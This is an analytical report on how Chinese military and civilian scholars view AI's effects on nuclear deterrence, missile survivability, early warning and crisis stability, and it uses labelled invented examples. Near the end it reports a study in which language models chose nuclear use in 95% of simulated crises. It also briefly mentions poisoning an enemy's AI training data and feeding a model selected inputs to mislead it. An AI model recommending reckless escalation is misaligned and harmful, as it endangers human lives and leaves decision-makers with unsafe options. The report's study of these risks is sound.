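# Chinese military scholars on AI, nuclear deterrence and strategic stability: the PLA National Defense University and its peers

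## Who in the Chinese military writes about AI and nuclear weapons, and what do they start from?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Since at least 2019, officers and scholars at PLA universities and research institutes, along with civilian academics, have written about how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. They ask whether AI could help an enemy find and destroy Chinese missiles, whether it should help detect an incoming attack or advise commanders, and whether it would make a crisis with the United States harder to control.

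China has published almost nothing about its own plans for AI in nuclear forces, so outsiders read Chinese military scholars' work for clues. Much of that work is about foreign forces. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, notes that PLA analysts publish openly on how the United States and Russia are bringing AI into their nuclear systems.

### The institutions

The institutions' English names are easy to mix up. The National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing teaches senior officers. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha is a science and engineering school. The Academy of Military Science (AMS), also in Beijing, is the PLA's central institute for doctrine. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles and was called the Second Artillery until 2016, has its own Command College.

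Three English-language surveys cover much of what these institutions publish. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects translated extracts. Alex Lewis Richter reviewed the debate for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, in June 2025. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank RAND, draws on PLA journals. Work from the Rocket Force is harder to find. The South China Morning Post's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024) cites a 2012 paper from the force's Command College, in which Wang Hongzhang argued that Western theory could not solve the problems of China's nuclear deterrence. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025) is by two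 civilian scholars, Ding and Jiang, from two Shanghai universities.

| Institution | Role | Example of published work | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDU | Educates senior officers | Article on conventional threats to nuclear forces, 2018 | Jamestown Foundation |
| NUDT | Science and engineering | Article on AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems, 2021 | Jamestown Foundation |
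| AMS | Doctrine and military science | Newspaper article on AI in targeting, 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
| Rocket Force Command College | Trains missile commanders | Paper on Western deterrence theory, 2012 | South China Morning Post |
| Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University | Civilian research | Paper on AI and attacks on nuclear forces, 2019 | Jamestown Foundation |

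### How much a text proves

A government white paper is the best evidence of declared policy. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its latest one on arms control in November 2025. According to Jiang (2026), it gives outer space, cyberspace and AI a chapter of their own for the first time, and says their military uses are creating new shocks to global strategic stability. Jiang adds that Beijing blames the unilateralism of particular countries rather than the technologies. But white papers also serve diplomatic purposes, and China has never disclosed how many warheads it has.

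A military textbook is evidence of what officers learn, but it is not a war plan. A commentary in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, shows what the leadership is willing to let the whole force read. However, the paper's contributors range from AMS researchers to members of an air defense brigade, and no single article amounts to a decision by the leadership. A journal article is the weakest evidence of the three, because it shows only that one author made an argument and an editor was able to print it.

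It is doubtful how much these writings influence decision-makers. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, cites Tong Zhao, who questions whether nuclear experts have much influence under Xi Jinping's centralized rule, and Gregory Kulacki, who points out that available military texts neither dictate nor directly reflect the leaders' views. Because China restricts discussion of nuclear matters, Cheng infers only that the leadership can probably tolerate the views that get published.

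Readers can also mistake borrowed ideas for Chinese plans. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts on how AI might serve nuclear forces, from better command systems to more autonomous missiles, but note that the two were following a 2019 article that James Johnson, a Western academic, published in an English-language journal.

The RAND review gives the best picture of what PLA authors write about AI when nuclear weapons are not the topic. Wang and colleagues examined more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with officers' statements and press reports. The main subject was the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, which PLA authors want AI to speed up. Logistics came next. The authors worried about scarce data, commanders who do not understand AI, and systems that an enemy could hack or deceive,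 but paid little attention to escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or AI acting outside human control.

Wang and colleagues call these omissions potential blind spots, but PLA authors may instead leave nuclear escalation, a sensitive subject, to other outlets or to classified work. The RAND team warns that journals may not represent what the PLA does in practice. The review is good evidence of the priorities of published research, but it reveals little about what nuclear planners think.

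### What NDU itself has published

NDU's main text is *Science of Military Strategy*, which it revised in August 2020. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core textbook for senior officers on planning and conducting war, with new material on "intelligentization", the PLA's word for building AI into its weapons, command and support systems. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated the book for its *In Their Own Words* series, calls it a "capstone document" on Chinese military strategy. The institute used an automated translation engine, so fine points of wording need checking against the Chinese.

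AMS publishes a different book, also titled the *Science of Military Strategy*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* discusses the AMS edition of December 2013. In that edition, RAND researchers noted, PLA authors suggested that China could launch on warning of an attack without breaking its pledge not to strike first. People often quote the *Science of Military Strategy* without saying which book they mean.

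Chapter 8 of the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020 edition) sorts nuclear deterrence into three levels. At the maximum level, a state with superior forces threatens to disarm its opponent in one massive first strike. At the minimum level, a state with few weapons threatens cities. In between, a state holds a force "sufficient and effective" enough to inflict damage the other side could not bear. The chapter describes China's approach as self-defense, limited, flexible and effective. It argues that stressing only "limited" would be one-sided, because a small number of weapons works only if they are reliable, and the nuclear force has to be capable of effective retaliation. On page 383, the book also calls for rapid response and for missiles on high alert.

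The 2020 edition looks more like a loosening of earlier doctrine than a new doctrine. Cheng cites a comparison by the Air Force's translators, who found that it dropped references to limits on China's nuclear forces that appeared in the 2017 edition. But its deterrence chapter still contains the word "limited" and a refusal to enter an arms race.

The chapter discusses AI under "people's war", the mobilization of the whole population, and not in its account of nuclear deterrence. The authors think AI and information technology have given people's war new vitality.

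There is not much beyond the textbook. Richter, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, identifies Zhang Yan as an NDU scholar and cites Zhang's March 2018 article in *Military History*. Zhang argues that advances in precision guidance and information networks since the Cold War allow conventional weapons to threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. AI would increase that threat, but Richter does not attribute this point to Zhang. Wang and colleagues list an author from NDU's Joint Operations College among those who wrote about AI in PLA Daily. That author's 2024 article was about kill chains.

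NDU has little identifiable published work on AI and nuclear weapons together. NUDT is the only PLA institute that Richter names as a source of arguments about the combination. The evidence here doesn't justify attributing a position on AI in nuclear command to NDU as an institution.

### The doctrine they start from

Chinese military writers mean more by deterrence than Americans do. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the South China Morning Post that China's military institutes use the word both for stopping a rival from acting and for forcing a rival to act. Western theorists treat the second separately, as coercion or compulsion. The PLA National Defense University textbook gives deterrence the same two functions. Jiang said that, as a result, some Chinese scholars take an American official's use of "deterrence" as a threat to bully.

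The reasoning on nuclear weapons starts from China's promise, in place since its first test in 1964, never to use them first, at any time or under any circumstances. A country that keeps such a promise must be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. For decades Chinese leaders thought that this took very few weapons, because the threat of losing a handful of cities would deter anyone. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany (Hui Zhang, *China's Nuclear Buildup*, 2026).

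A small nuclear force has to be hard to find. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* (2025), Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, describes how China tried to manage this. At first China kept the number of its weapons secret, so that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed them all. When American detection improved and secrecy was no longer enough, China put missiles on submarines and road vehicles. The United States responded by improving its submarine tracking and working on ways to watch mobile missiles from space. These are tools of counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

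Missile defense alarms Chinese experts most. Li Bin argues that an American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons, so the United States would then need only a few interceptors to stop the rest. By his logic, a defense that would be useless against a full Russian attack could be good enough against China's surviving weapons.

Foreign officials have long doubted China's no-first-use pledge. Cheng finds that China still appears to follow it in doctrine and operations, but thinks its leaders would consider dropping it if they faced a threat to their existence. Cheng cites a 2004 manual for the missile force, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, which suggests they would.

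### The buildup and two explanations for it

The force is no longer so small. Hui Zhang estimates that it grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 today, and counts some 320 new silos for intercontinental missiles, all built since 2020 in three desert fields. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 620 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon put the total in the "low 600s" and noted that production had slowed, but still expected more than 1,000 by 2030.

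These figures are less certain than they look. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They believe China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers, a much lower state of readiness than the high alert that the NDU textbook recommends. Older American forecasts also give reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s.

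Hui Zhang thinks China is expanding its nuclear force because its main adversary has changed, while its strategy has stayed the same. China built its 1980s force to hit Soviet cities and stopped once it could. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and American counterforce and missile defenses meant the old force no longer met their existing standard of being able to strike back reliably. Some in Washington think the strategy itself has changed. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, called the expansion a "strategic breakout", and some officials and analysts believe China wants parity with the United States, the means to coerce its neighbors, or a force for limited nuclear war.

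Warhead totals can't show whether China's buildup is meant to survive an attack or to coerce, since a bigger force helps with both. The types of weapon are better evidence. Silos and longer-range submarine missiles fit Zhang's account well, but low-yield weapons for regional use fit it less well. Kristensen and colleagues report that the Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing warheads below 10 kilotons. The American claim that China seeks parity looks the weakest, because even the Pentagon's highest past projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current US stockpile. Cheng also doubts that parity is the goal, but thinks China is likely considering more tactical weapons for a possible Taiwan conflict.

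### What "strategic stability" means in Chinese

In the usual American sense, strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Crisis stability is the part that concerns the pressure to fire first during a confrontation. It is low if each side believes it must use its missiles or lose them, even if both would prefer peace.

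Chinese scholars disagree about what "strategic stability" means. Li Bin, writing for Brookings, describes one school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, that uses the term for how steady relations between states are overall, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This view is widespread among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners, and it may be why the agendas of nuclear talks involving Chinese experts often include general topics. The other school, which uses a narrow definition, includes Li Bin and Lu Yin, who wrote a Chinese book on the theory and practice of strategic stability. Li Bin calls Lu a "military scholar" but names no institution, which isn't enough evidence to attribute the narrow definition to the NDU.

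By that narrow definition, some of what the PLA National Defense University teaches looks risky. Its textbook's methods of deterrence include exercises that leave an opponent unable to tell routine training from the start of an operation, movements of strategic nuclear weapons, and electronic or cyber attacks on an enemy's command, early warning and missile defense systems. The textbook presents these as ways to frighten an opponent out of fighting, and its discussion of limited military strikes warns that an operation can escalate into war. But an opponent whose warning radars have just stopped working may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

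## Do they think AI threatens China's ability to strike back?

Many Chinese military scholars worry that AI will help American forces find China's nuclear missiles, destroy most of them on land or at sea, and shoot down the few that China manages to launch. Other Chinese experts reply that mountains, oceans and concrete will protect enough of the force to strike back, whatever AI can do.

The fear is that China and the United States will no longer be mutually vulnerable, meaning that neither can attack the other without exposing itself to a devastating reply. China has sought this relationship for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Many Chinese nuclear experts believe it discourages both arms races and the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis.

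### From finding a missile to stopping the last one

Ding and Jiang, the two civilian scholars from Shanghai, described the danger in detail in 2025. In their account, AI sorts data from satellites, drones, ground sensors and intercepted communications faster than human analysts can, and picks out launch sites or unusual activity. Other writers add data from underwater drones. American forces then use the results to locate missile bases and submarines, and destroy them with nuclear or conventional weapons. AI-improved missile defenses intercept whatever China still manages to fire. Ding and Jiang conclude that this would give Washington a stronger reason to strike first.

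Gains at each step of an attack add up to a large effect. In an invented example, an attacker targets 100 mobile launchers. If it finds half of them and destroys 80% of those it finds, 60 survive. If both rates rise to 90%, only 19 survive. If each survivor then fires one missile and defenses can stop 15 missiles, 45 get through in the first case and only four in the second. Even four hydrogen bombs would be a catastrophe, and by Mao's reasoning in 1958, that might have been enough to deter an attack.

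The evidence for the missile defense step is thin. Ding and Jiang point out that the US Missile Defense Agency is using machine learning to track targets and tell them apart. They also cite Pathfinder, a system that analyzes data from North America's northern warning network. But by their account, Pathfinder has so far proved effective against small drones, which are very different targets from nuclear warheads arriving from space.

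Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng addressed this question in August 2018 for the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, a civilian institute. According to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, they argued that AI could do harm well before it could destroy a country's second-strike capability, because it would only have to weaken the credibility of retaliation.

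With the invented force, a Chinese leader who doesn't know whether the United States can find half the launchers or nine-tenths of them has to plan for 19 survivors, even if the real number would be 60. An American leader who believes the United States can find nine-tenths may take bigger risks in a crisis. Chen and Zhu thought leaders unsure of their force's survival would feel more pressure to strike first, or would build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence.

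Their argument is hard to refute with technical evidence, because it is about what leaders believe. But doubt also restrains the attacker, because an American president would have to trust a system that nobody had tested in a nuclear war, and would learn of its mistakes when China launched the missiles it had failed to find. Chen and Zhu also wrote that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, and that the instability AI causes was "not completely unsolvable".

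### The New York Times review

For a New York Times article published on November 23, 2026, chief China correspondent Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former US officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Buckley found researchers warning that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at AMS thought AI could shorten American decision-making to 90 seconds or less.

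Buckley's interviewees mostly confirmed that the fear is real. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing believes AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao, a civilian scholar at the Tsinghua center, wrote that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, thought the American lead in advanced chips added to the worry.

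None of this shows that the United States can do what the researchers fear. As Noude (2026) notes in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, the review records fears and forecasts but does not demonstrate that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. The review also contains no official statement from Beijing, and civilians as well as military authors wrote the studies, so "China's military fears" is too strong a summary.

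It is also hard to tell how common the fear is. Scholars who see no danger have less reason to write about it, so studies on AI and nuclear weapons will overrepresent those who do see one. The RAND researchers, who were not looking for nuclear topics, found PLA authors mainly interested in speeding up China's own strikes.

### Mobile missiles

Ding and Jiang think AI could undo the protection China gets from moving its missiles by road. They describe American stealth drones dropping sensors, and software that combines the signals into a constantly updated picture of missile sites and patrol patterns. They also mention a University of Missouri team that trained an algorithm to spot suspected Chinese air defense missile sites in satellite images.

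These examples are weaker than they sound. Finding an air defense site is easier than following a truck that moves and hides. The account of the sensors comes from a 2015 article by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, and Chinese authors often rely on such foreign material. Saalman notes that Western writing and American advances inform their academic analyses, so agreement between Chinese and American authors isn't independent confirmation.

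The sceptics mostly point to geography. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies*, cited by Richter for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that drones and other autonomous vehicles would struggle to hunt launchers in mountain caves and other remote places. Other sceptics, whose work Su and Yuan translated, add that the data needed to find nuclear weapons is limited and difficult to analyze. Caves protect launchers well, but a launcher usually has to come out to fire. Its survival then depends on whether an attacker can spot and hit it while it is outside, which is when faster data processing would help the attacker most.

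Missiles in silos never move, and outside analysts have already counted China's new silos, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them. The silos rely on strong construction and large numbers to survive an attack. Chen and Zhu gave stronger silos as an example of how a country could keep its ability to strike back despite AI.

### Submarines and underwater drones

Nuclear powers value submarines for retaliation because they can hide in deep water for long periods. Chinese analysts think AI and remote sensing could let unmanned underwater vehicles follow a submarine continuously. Richter explains for the Jamestown Foundation that these drones are fairly cheap, so a navy could place many of them at the choke points that submarines must pass through to reach their patrol areas. After identifying a submarine, a drone could follow it, keep it out of certain waters or help destroy it.

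China has particular reason to worry because it has six ballistic missile submarines and the United States has 14. A scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in December 2024 that researchers were studying the effect of AI because China's submarines are fewer and perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. But the same drones could also threaten American submarines, and Richter describes them partly as an opportunity for the PLA.

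Sceptics answer that the sea is too big. The 2020 article argues that no country could deploy enough drones to cover the area needed to track and destroy submarines. This argument is strong for searches of the open ocean, but weaker for drones waiting at choke points, where the area is small.

Longer-range missiles are one way to reduce the problem, because a submarine that can reach its targets from waters near home has fewer choke points to pass. On July 6, 2026, China fired what analysts believe was a JL-2 missile from a submarine. It flew more than 7,200 kilometers, which Kristensen and colleagues describe as the first test of its full range. A JL-2 fired from waters near China could reach Alaska or Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3.

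### Drone swarms

An opinion article in PLA Daily on July 20, 2021 warned about swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their own movements. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it argued that swarms could get through several layers of air defense and strike first at the missile launchers, command systems and early warning sensors that China would need to retaliate. This would give the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War term for a balance in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

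The same Chinese phrase appears in a passage that Su and Yuan translated, but that passage is about the danger of combining machine learning with conventional weapons in general. According to the passage, countries will want the ability to disarm an opponent even if they don't plan to use it, because it gives them more bargaining power. This danger is more plausible than a surprise attack by drones, since a threat can work without being carried out.

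The sceptics have the better case on swarms themselves. The 2020 article points out that drones carrying conventional explosives can't do much damage to a reinforced silo and don't fly as far as ballistic missiles. China's desert silos are also far from the coast. But this argument doesn't cover radars and communications equipment, which are much easier to damage than silos. A swarm that blinded China's sensors could make a later missile attack more effective. Analysts at NUDT have raised a similar worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

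Some sceptics go further and say AI will matter mainly in conventional war. In passages from a collection Su and Yuan published in 2023, they argue that AI cannot fundamentally change the ability of American, Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons to survive an attack and get past defenses. Enough weapons would remain to inflict unacceptable losses, they say, so no major power has a motive to strike first. Some of them limit the claim to the short term. It seems safer for the United States and Russia, which each have about 1,800 deployed warheads, than for China, whose force is much smaller.

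### What Chinese authors propose

Most of the proposals would make the missiles harder to find or stop. Ding and Jiang describe China's answer as better mobility, concealment and ability to get past defenses. Their examples are the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads, and the DF-17, a shorter-range hypersonic missile. They also want China to weaken American surveillance and command systems, and list progress in electronic warfare, drones, directed-energy weapons and anti-submarine warfare.

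According to Saalman, Chen and Zhu suggested that a defender could target the attacker's information by attacking its sensors, using adversarial networks (AI that can produce convincing fakes), or adopting strategic deception. A text that Su and Yuan translated mentions hiding mobile launchers or altering their design, and corrupting an enemy's AI training data so that the AI misclassifies what it detects. The text presents these tricks as a danger to any country that relies on AI for intelligence, but China could use them too.

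Other authors want to use AI in China's own missiles. One group hopes to add it to a missile's onboard radar to help the radar recognize targets and resist jamming. Noude writes that some studies in the New York Times review examine how AI could help the Rocket Force's hypersonic and ballistic missiles get around enemy defenses. Saalman lists the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles among Chinese systems thought to use AI for guidance or maneuver.

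China can also build more missiles. The table uses the invented force to compare this roughly with the alternatives. It starts from the bad case, in which the attacker finds 90% of the launchers and destroys 90% of those it finds, and again assumes one missile per launcher.

| Invented case | Launchers | Survive the attack | Stopped by defenses | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 100 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
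| Twice as many launchers | 200 | 38 | 15 | 23 |
| Better hiding, so that the attacker finds only half | 100 | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Better penetration of defenses | 100 | 19 | 5 | 14 |

With these numbers, hiding missiles helps more than doubling their number. But a larger force still appeals to a cautious planner, because a government can count its new missiles but can't be sure that its hiding places still work. This is especially true if the attacker might run out of weapons before hitting every target.

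Fear of AI gives Chinese planners another reason to continue their nuclear buildup. That fear probably did not start the buildup, which Hui Zhang attributes to a wider change in how China's leaders saw the United States.

Reacting faster can also save missiles, because an attacker can't destroy them on the ground once they have launched. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* traces this idea to China's 2015 defense white paper, which listed rapid response among the ways to improve survivability. But a faster reaction risks a launch on a false alarm.

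### Why the fear could feed an arms race

Ding and Jiang expect American AI and Chinese countermeasures to drive each other. China can't tell how well the American systems work, so it arms against what they might be able to do. Washington sees the new Chinese weapons and responds. Ding and Jiang base this on the arms control scholar Li Bin's point that governments arm against the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one.

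Rivals have traditionally calmed such fears by showing that their intentions are defensive and by letting the other side check their weapons. Ding and Jiang think AI makes both harder. The same drone can scout or attack, and outsiders can't easily see why an AI system makes its choices. Inspectors can count silos and missiles, but military software can sit inside ordinary computing facilities and change within weeks or months. Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to tell from a model's training data and settings how it would behave.

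Governments controlled early nuclear technology and could restrict its spread, but private companies now develop much of the most advanced AI. Ding and Jiang argue that having more participants makes agreements harder to reach and that the pursuit of profit spreads the technology.

Their account of who starts the race is one-sided. They present American programs as a bid for hegemony and Chinese programs as a forced response, although Chinese advances in hunting submarines would worry American planners for the same reasons they give. Their remedies are more balanced. They want China to improve its ability to fight with AI, but also to promote international rules and look for common ground with Washington.

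Limits on nuclear weapons look less attractive from this position. According to Noude, the New York Times suggested that fear of AI could make China less open to capping its arsenal. A cap would limit the number of Chinese launchers while American software could keep improving. In the invented example, China could keep to a limit of 100 launchers, and the number likely to survive could fall from 60 to 19 without the United States breaking any rule. Inspections might make matters worse by revealing where the launchers are.

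Besides AI, the two countries' political relationship is also an obstacle. By 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese officials were already saying that the countries should stabilize that relationship before they took on nuclear issues.

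## Do they think AI makes early warning, command and crises safer or more dangerous?

Chinese military scholars think AI could do both. Many hope it will help officers recognize a real attack sooner and give leaders longer to decide. Others warn that AI could turn bad data into a convincing false alarm, or that faster decisions and cyberattacks could push a crisis toward nuclear war. PLA authors who discuss the final decision say a person should make it.

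### From sensor to leader

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a country orders and uses nuclear weapons. The early-warning part of China's NC3 has two main kinds of sensor, according to the Pentagon's 2025 report. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and large ground-based radars pick up the missile later, once it has climbed above the horizon. Officers at a command center then have to judge whether an attack is under way and tell the leadership, which can order the missile units to retaliate.

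The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. Strategists call this early warning counterstrike, or launch on warning. If most of China's warheads are in storage, as Kristensen and colleagues believe, it may still be some way from being able to do this with most of its force.

Chinese authors mostly want to use AI in the middle of this chain, between the sensors and the leaders. In a 2025 review for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter describes their worry that commanders will be overwhelmed by information about an enemy's actions. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun argued in 2022 in *Foreign Affairs Review*, a civilian journal, that AI could screen the data, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones. A 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence* went further and proposed that AI suggest responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

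They argue that all this gives leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and officers need 12 of those minutes to sort and check the data. If AI does the job in four, leaders gain eight minutes to think, call the other side or wait for better information. But a military that worries about losing its missiles on the ground could use the same eight minutes to launch earlier. AI makes the decision safer only if the procedures reserve the extra time for questioning the warning.

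The PLA is already trying to buy tools of this general kind. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, examines thousands of purchasing requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It finds that the PLA wanted decision support systems, better sensors and software to combine data, partly to speed up decisions. The requests cover the whole military, so they don't show that nuclear commanders will get these tools.

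### What could go wrong with the data

No country has ever fired a salvo of nuclear missiles at another, so an AI model for nuclear warning would have to learn from tests, exercises and simulations. Richter cites one Chinese observer who thinks the shortage of good training data would make such models unreliable. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes similar concerns among Chinese experts about military AI in general. They worry about how the PLA collects and manages data, and about its weak testing standards.

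An enemy could also deliberately supply bad data. PLA Daily warned in July 2021 that an adversary who understood how a model weighs information could selectively show and hide information until the model produced the wrong conclusion. In October 2021 an article in the journal *Information Security and Communications Privacy* warned about deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings. Someone could fake a video or phone call of a senior leader and leak it to another country's intelligence service, which might take it as evidence of an attack.

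All these errors are harder to catch because even an AI system's operators often can't see how it reached a conclusion. An officer with a few minutes to check an alarm needs to know what set it off.

Two Chinese military institutes published a study in 2026 on the danger of adopting AI too hastily. According to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper summarizing the New York Times review, the institutes warned that haste could endanger command and control, because algorithms might amplify false or misleading data in a crisis and lead commanders to disastrous decisions. Noude also mentions the study, in less detail. Neither account gives the study's title, its authors or the names of the institutes, so it is not evidence of what NDU thinks.

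American forces nearly made this kind of mistake earlier in 2026. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which made it look reliable. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. The incident involved no nuclear forces or warning systems, but it brought two nuclear powers close to a confrontation through the kind of error the Chinese study describes. Officials also had time to check the intelligence, which they might not have if missiles were on the way.

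AI that proposes options raises a different problem, because the options may be reckless. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Those were simulations, and a military would presumably build and test its own system. But commanders under pressure may struggle to think beyond the options on the screen.

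### Two sensors or one combined judgement

Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in 2026, argue that China's pursuit of speed could weaken an important safeguard. The US military follows a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before the country retaliates. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. China now has both kinds of sensor and could follow the same rule.

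Richter and Tom think China probably doesn't require a second sensor to confirm a missile warning, because waiting for one takes time and the NDU textbook calls for a rapid response. Chinese engineers are also working on data fusion, the combining of readings from several sensors into one judgement, often by machine learning. Fusion is fast, reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if a sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the combined result may not be able to tell whether two sensors detected a missile or one sensor gave a convincing false reading.

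An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Officers work eight-hour watches, and each of two sensors falsely reports an attack once in 1,000 watches. If the errors are independent, both sensors will be wrong on the same watch only once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A fused judgement that gives a false alarm once in 10,000 watches is better than either sensor alone, but it gives false alarms 100 times as often as both sensors do together. In the table, each sensor also misses one real attack in 100, and the fused system misses one in 1,000.

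| Invented rule for reporting an attack | False alarms | Average time between false alarms | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 watches | About 900 years | About 2 in 100 |
| One fused judgement | 1 in 10,000 watches | About 9 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either sensor is enough | About 2 in 1,000 watches | About half a year | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column shows why a planner might still prefer fusion. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents false alarms but means missing more real attacks, and a country that expects to lose most of its missiles on the ground has good reason to fear a missed attack.

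The two-sensor rule also protects less if the sensors' errors aren't independent. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms came from something that also fooled the second, such as a hacked data link, both would be wrong about once in 10,000 watches, which is no better than the fused system.

### How good the evidence is

Richter and Tom rely largely on technical papers. In a 2021 paper, authors from units linked to the PLA's Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang designed a system that combines sensor data to recognize ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. PLA-affiliated authors published similar work using AI models in 2017 and 2018.

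Chinese engineers take false alarms seriously. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes them in infrared satellites in 2019, and reviewed ways to suppress them in 2020. In 2021, three other Chinese experts proposed comparing several scans of the area where a real target should appear next, to discard random blips. Richter and Tom find no political or procedural safeguards, and infer that the PLA would rather reduce false alarms with better technology than with rules that slow it down.

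Richter and Tom also report that the head of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. The praise is more direct evidence that the PLA values speed, though removing a security measure is not the same as dropping a check on whether an attack is real. They cite a November 2025 item from the "National Defense University", without saying whether they mean the Chinese university or its American namesake.

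None of this proves that China lacks a two-sensor rule. Engineers publish papers about algorithms, but a rule for authorizing nuclear retaliation would almost certainly be secret. A military can also fuse data for speed and keep the separate readings for confirmation. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion doesn't rule out dual phenomenology and that outsiders can't judge the matter with high confidence. They say they would change their minds if Chinese texts gave fused results only an advisory role, described separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or showed leaders discussing false alarms more, but they have found little of this so far.

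An older study points the same way. In April 2018 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The analysis is now more than eight years old, and both China's warning system and AI have changed a great deal since then.

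Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers all raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was criticizing President Biden's nuclear policy, but Richter and Tom read the argument as an indirect criticism of China's policy too.

### Less time to decide

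Two AMS researchers put the usual time for American nuclear decision-making at 15 to 30 minutes and think AI could cut it to 90 seconds or less. Stanciuc and Noude both quote the claim from the New York Times review, and neither mentions a test or calculation behind it.

The researchers used 90 seconds to describe how fast Washington could decide, but Al Bayan presents it as the time leaders would have to decide in a nuclear crisis. AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, so China would have as long as before between an American launch and the first explosion.

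Faster American decisions would matter more before the launch. A mobile launcher may be in the open for only a short time, so an attacker who needs half an hour to decide may lose the target. Gerald C. Brown, the former State Department analyst, warned that Washington might become able to strike as soon as it saw Chinese missiles move. If Beijing believed that, it might fear that moving launchers out of their shelters in a crisis, which is meant to protect them, would provoke an attack. Leaving them inside would also be risky if the Americans knew where the shelters were. According to Al Bayan, the AMS researchers think China's leaders might have to choose between launching on warning and losing the whole arsenal.

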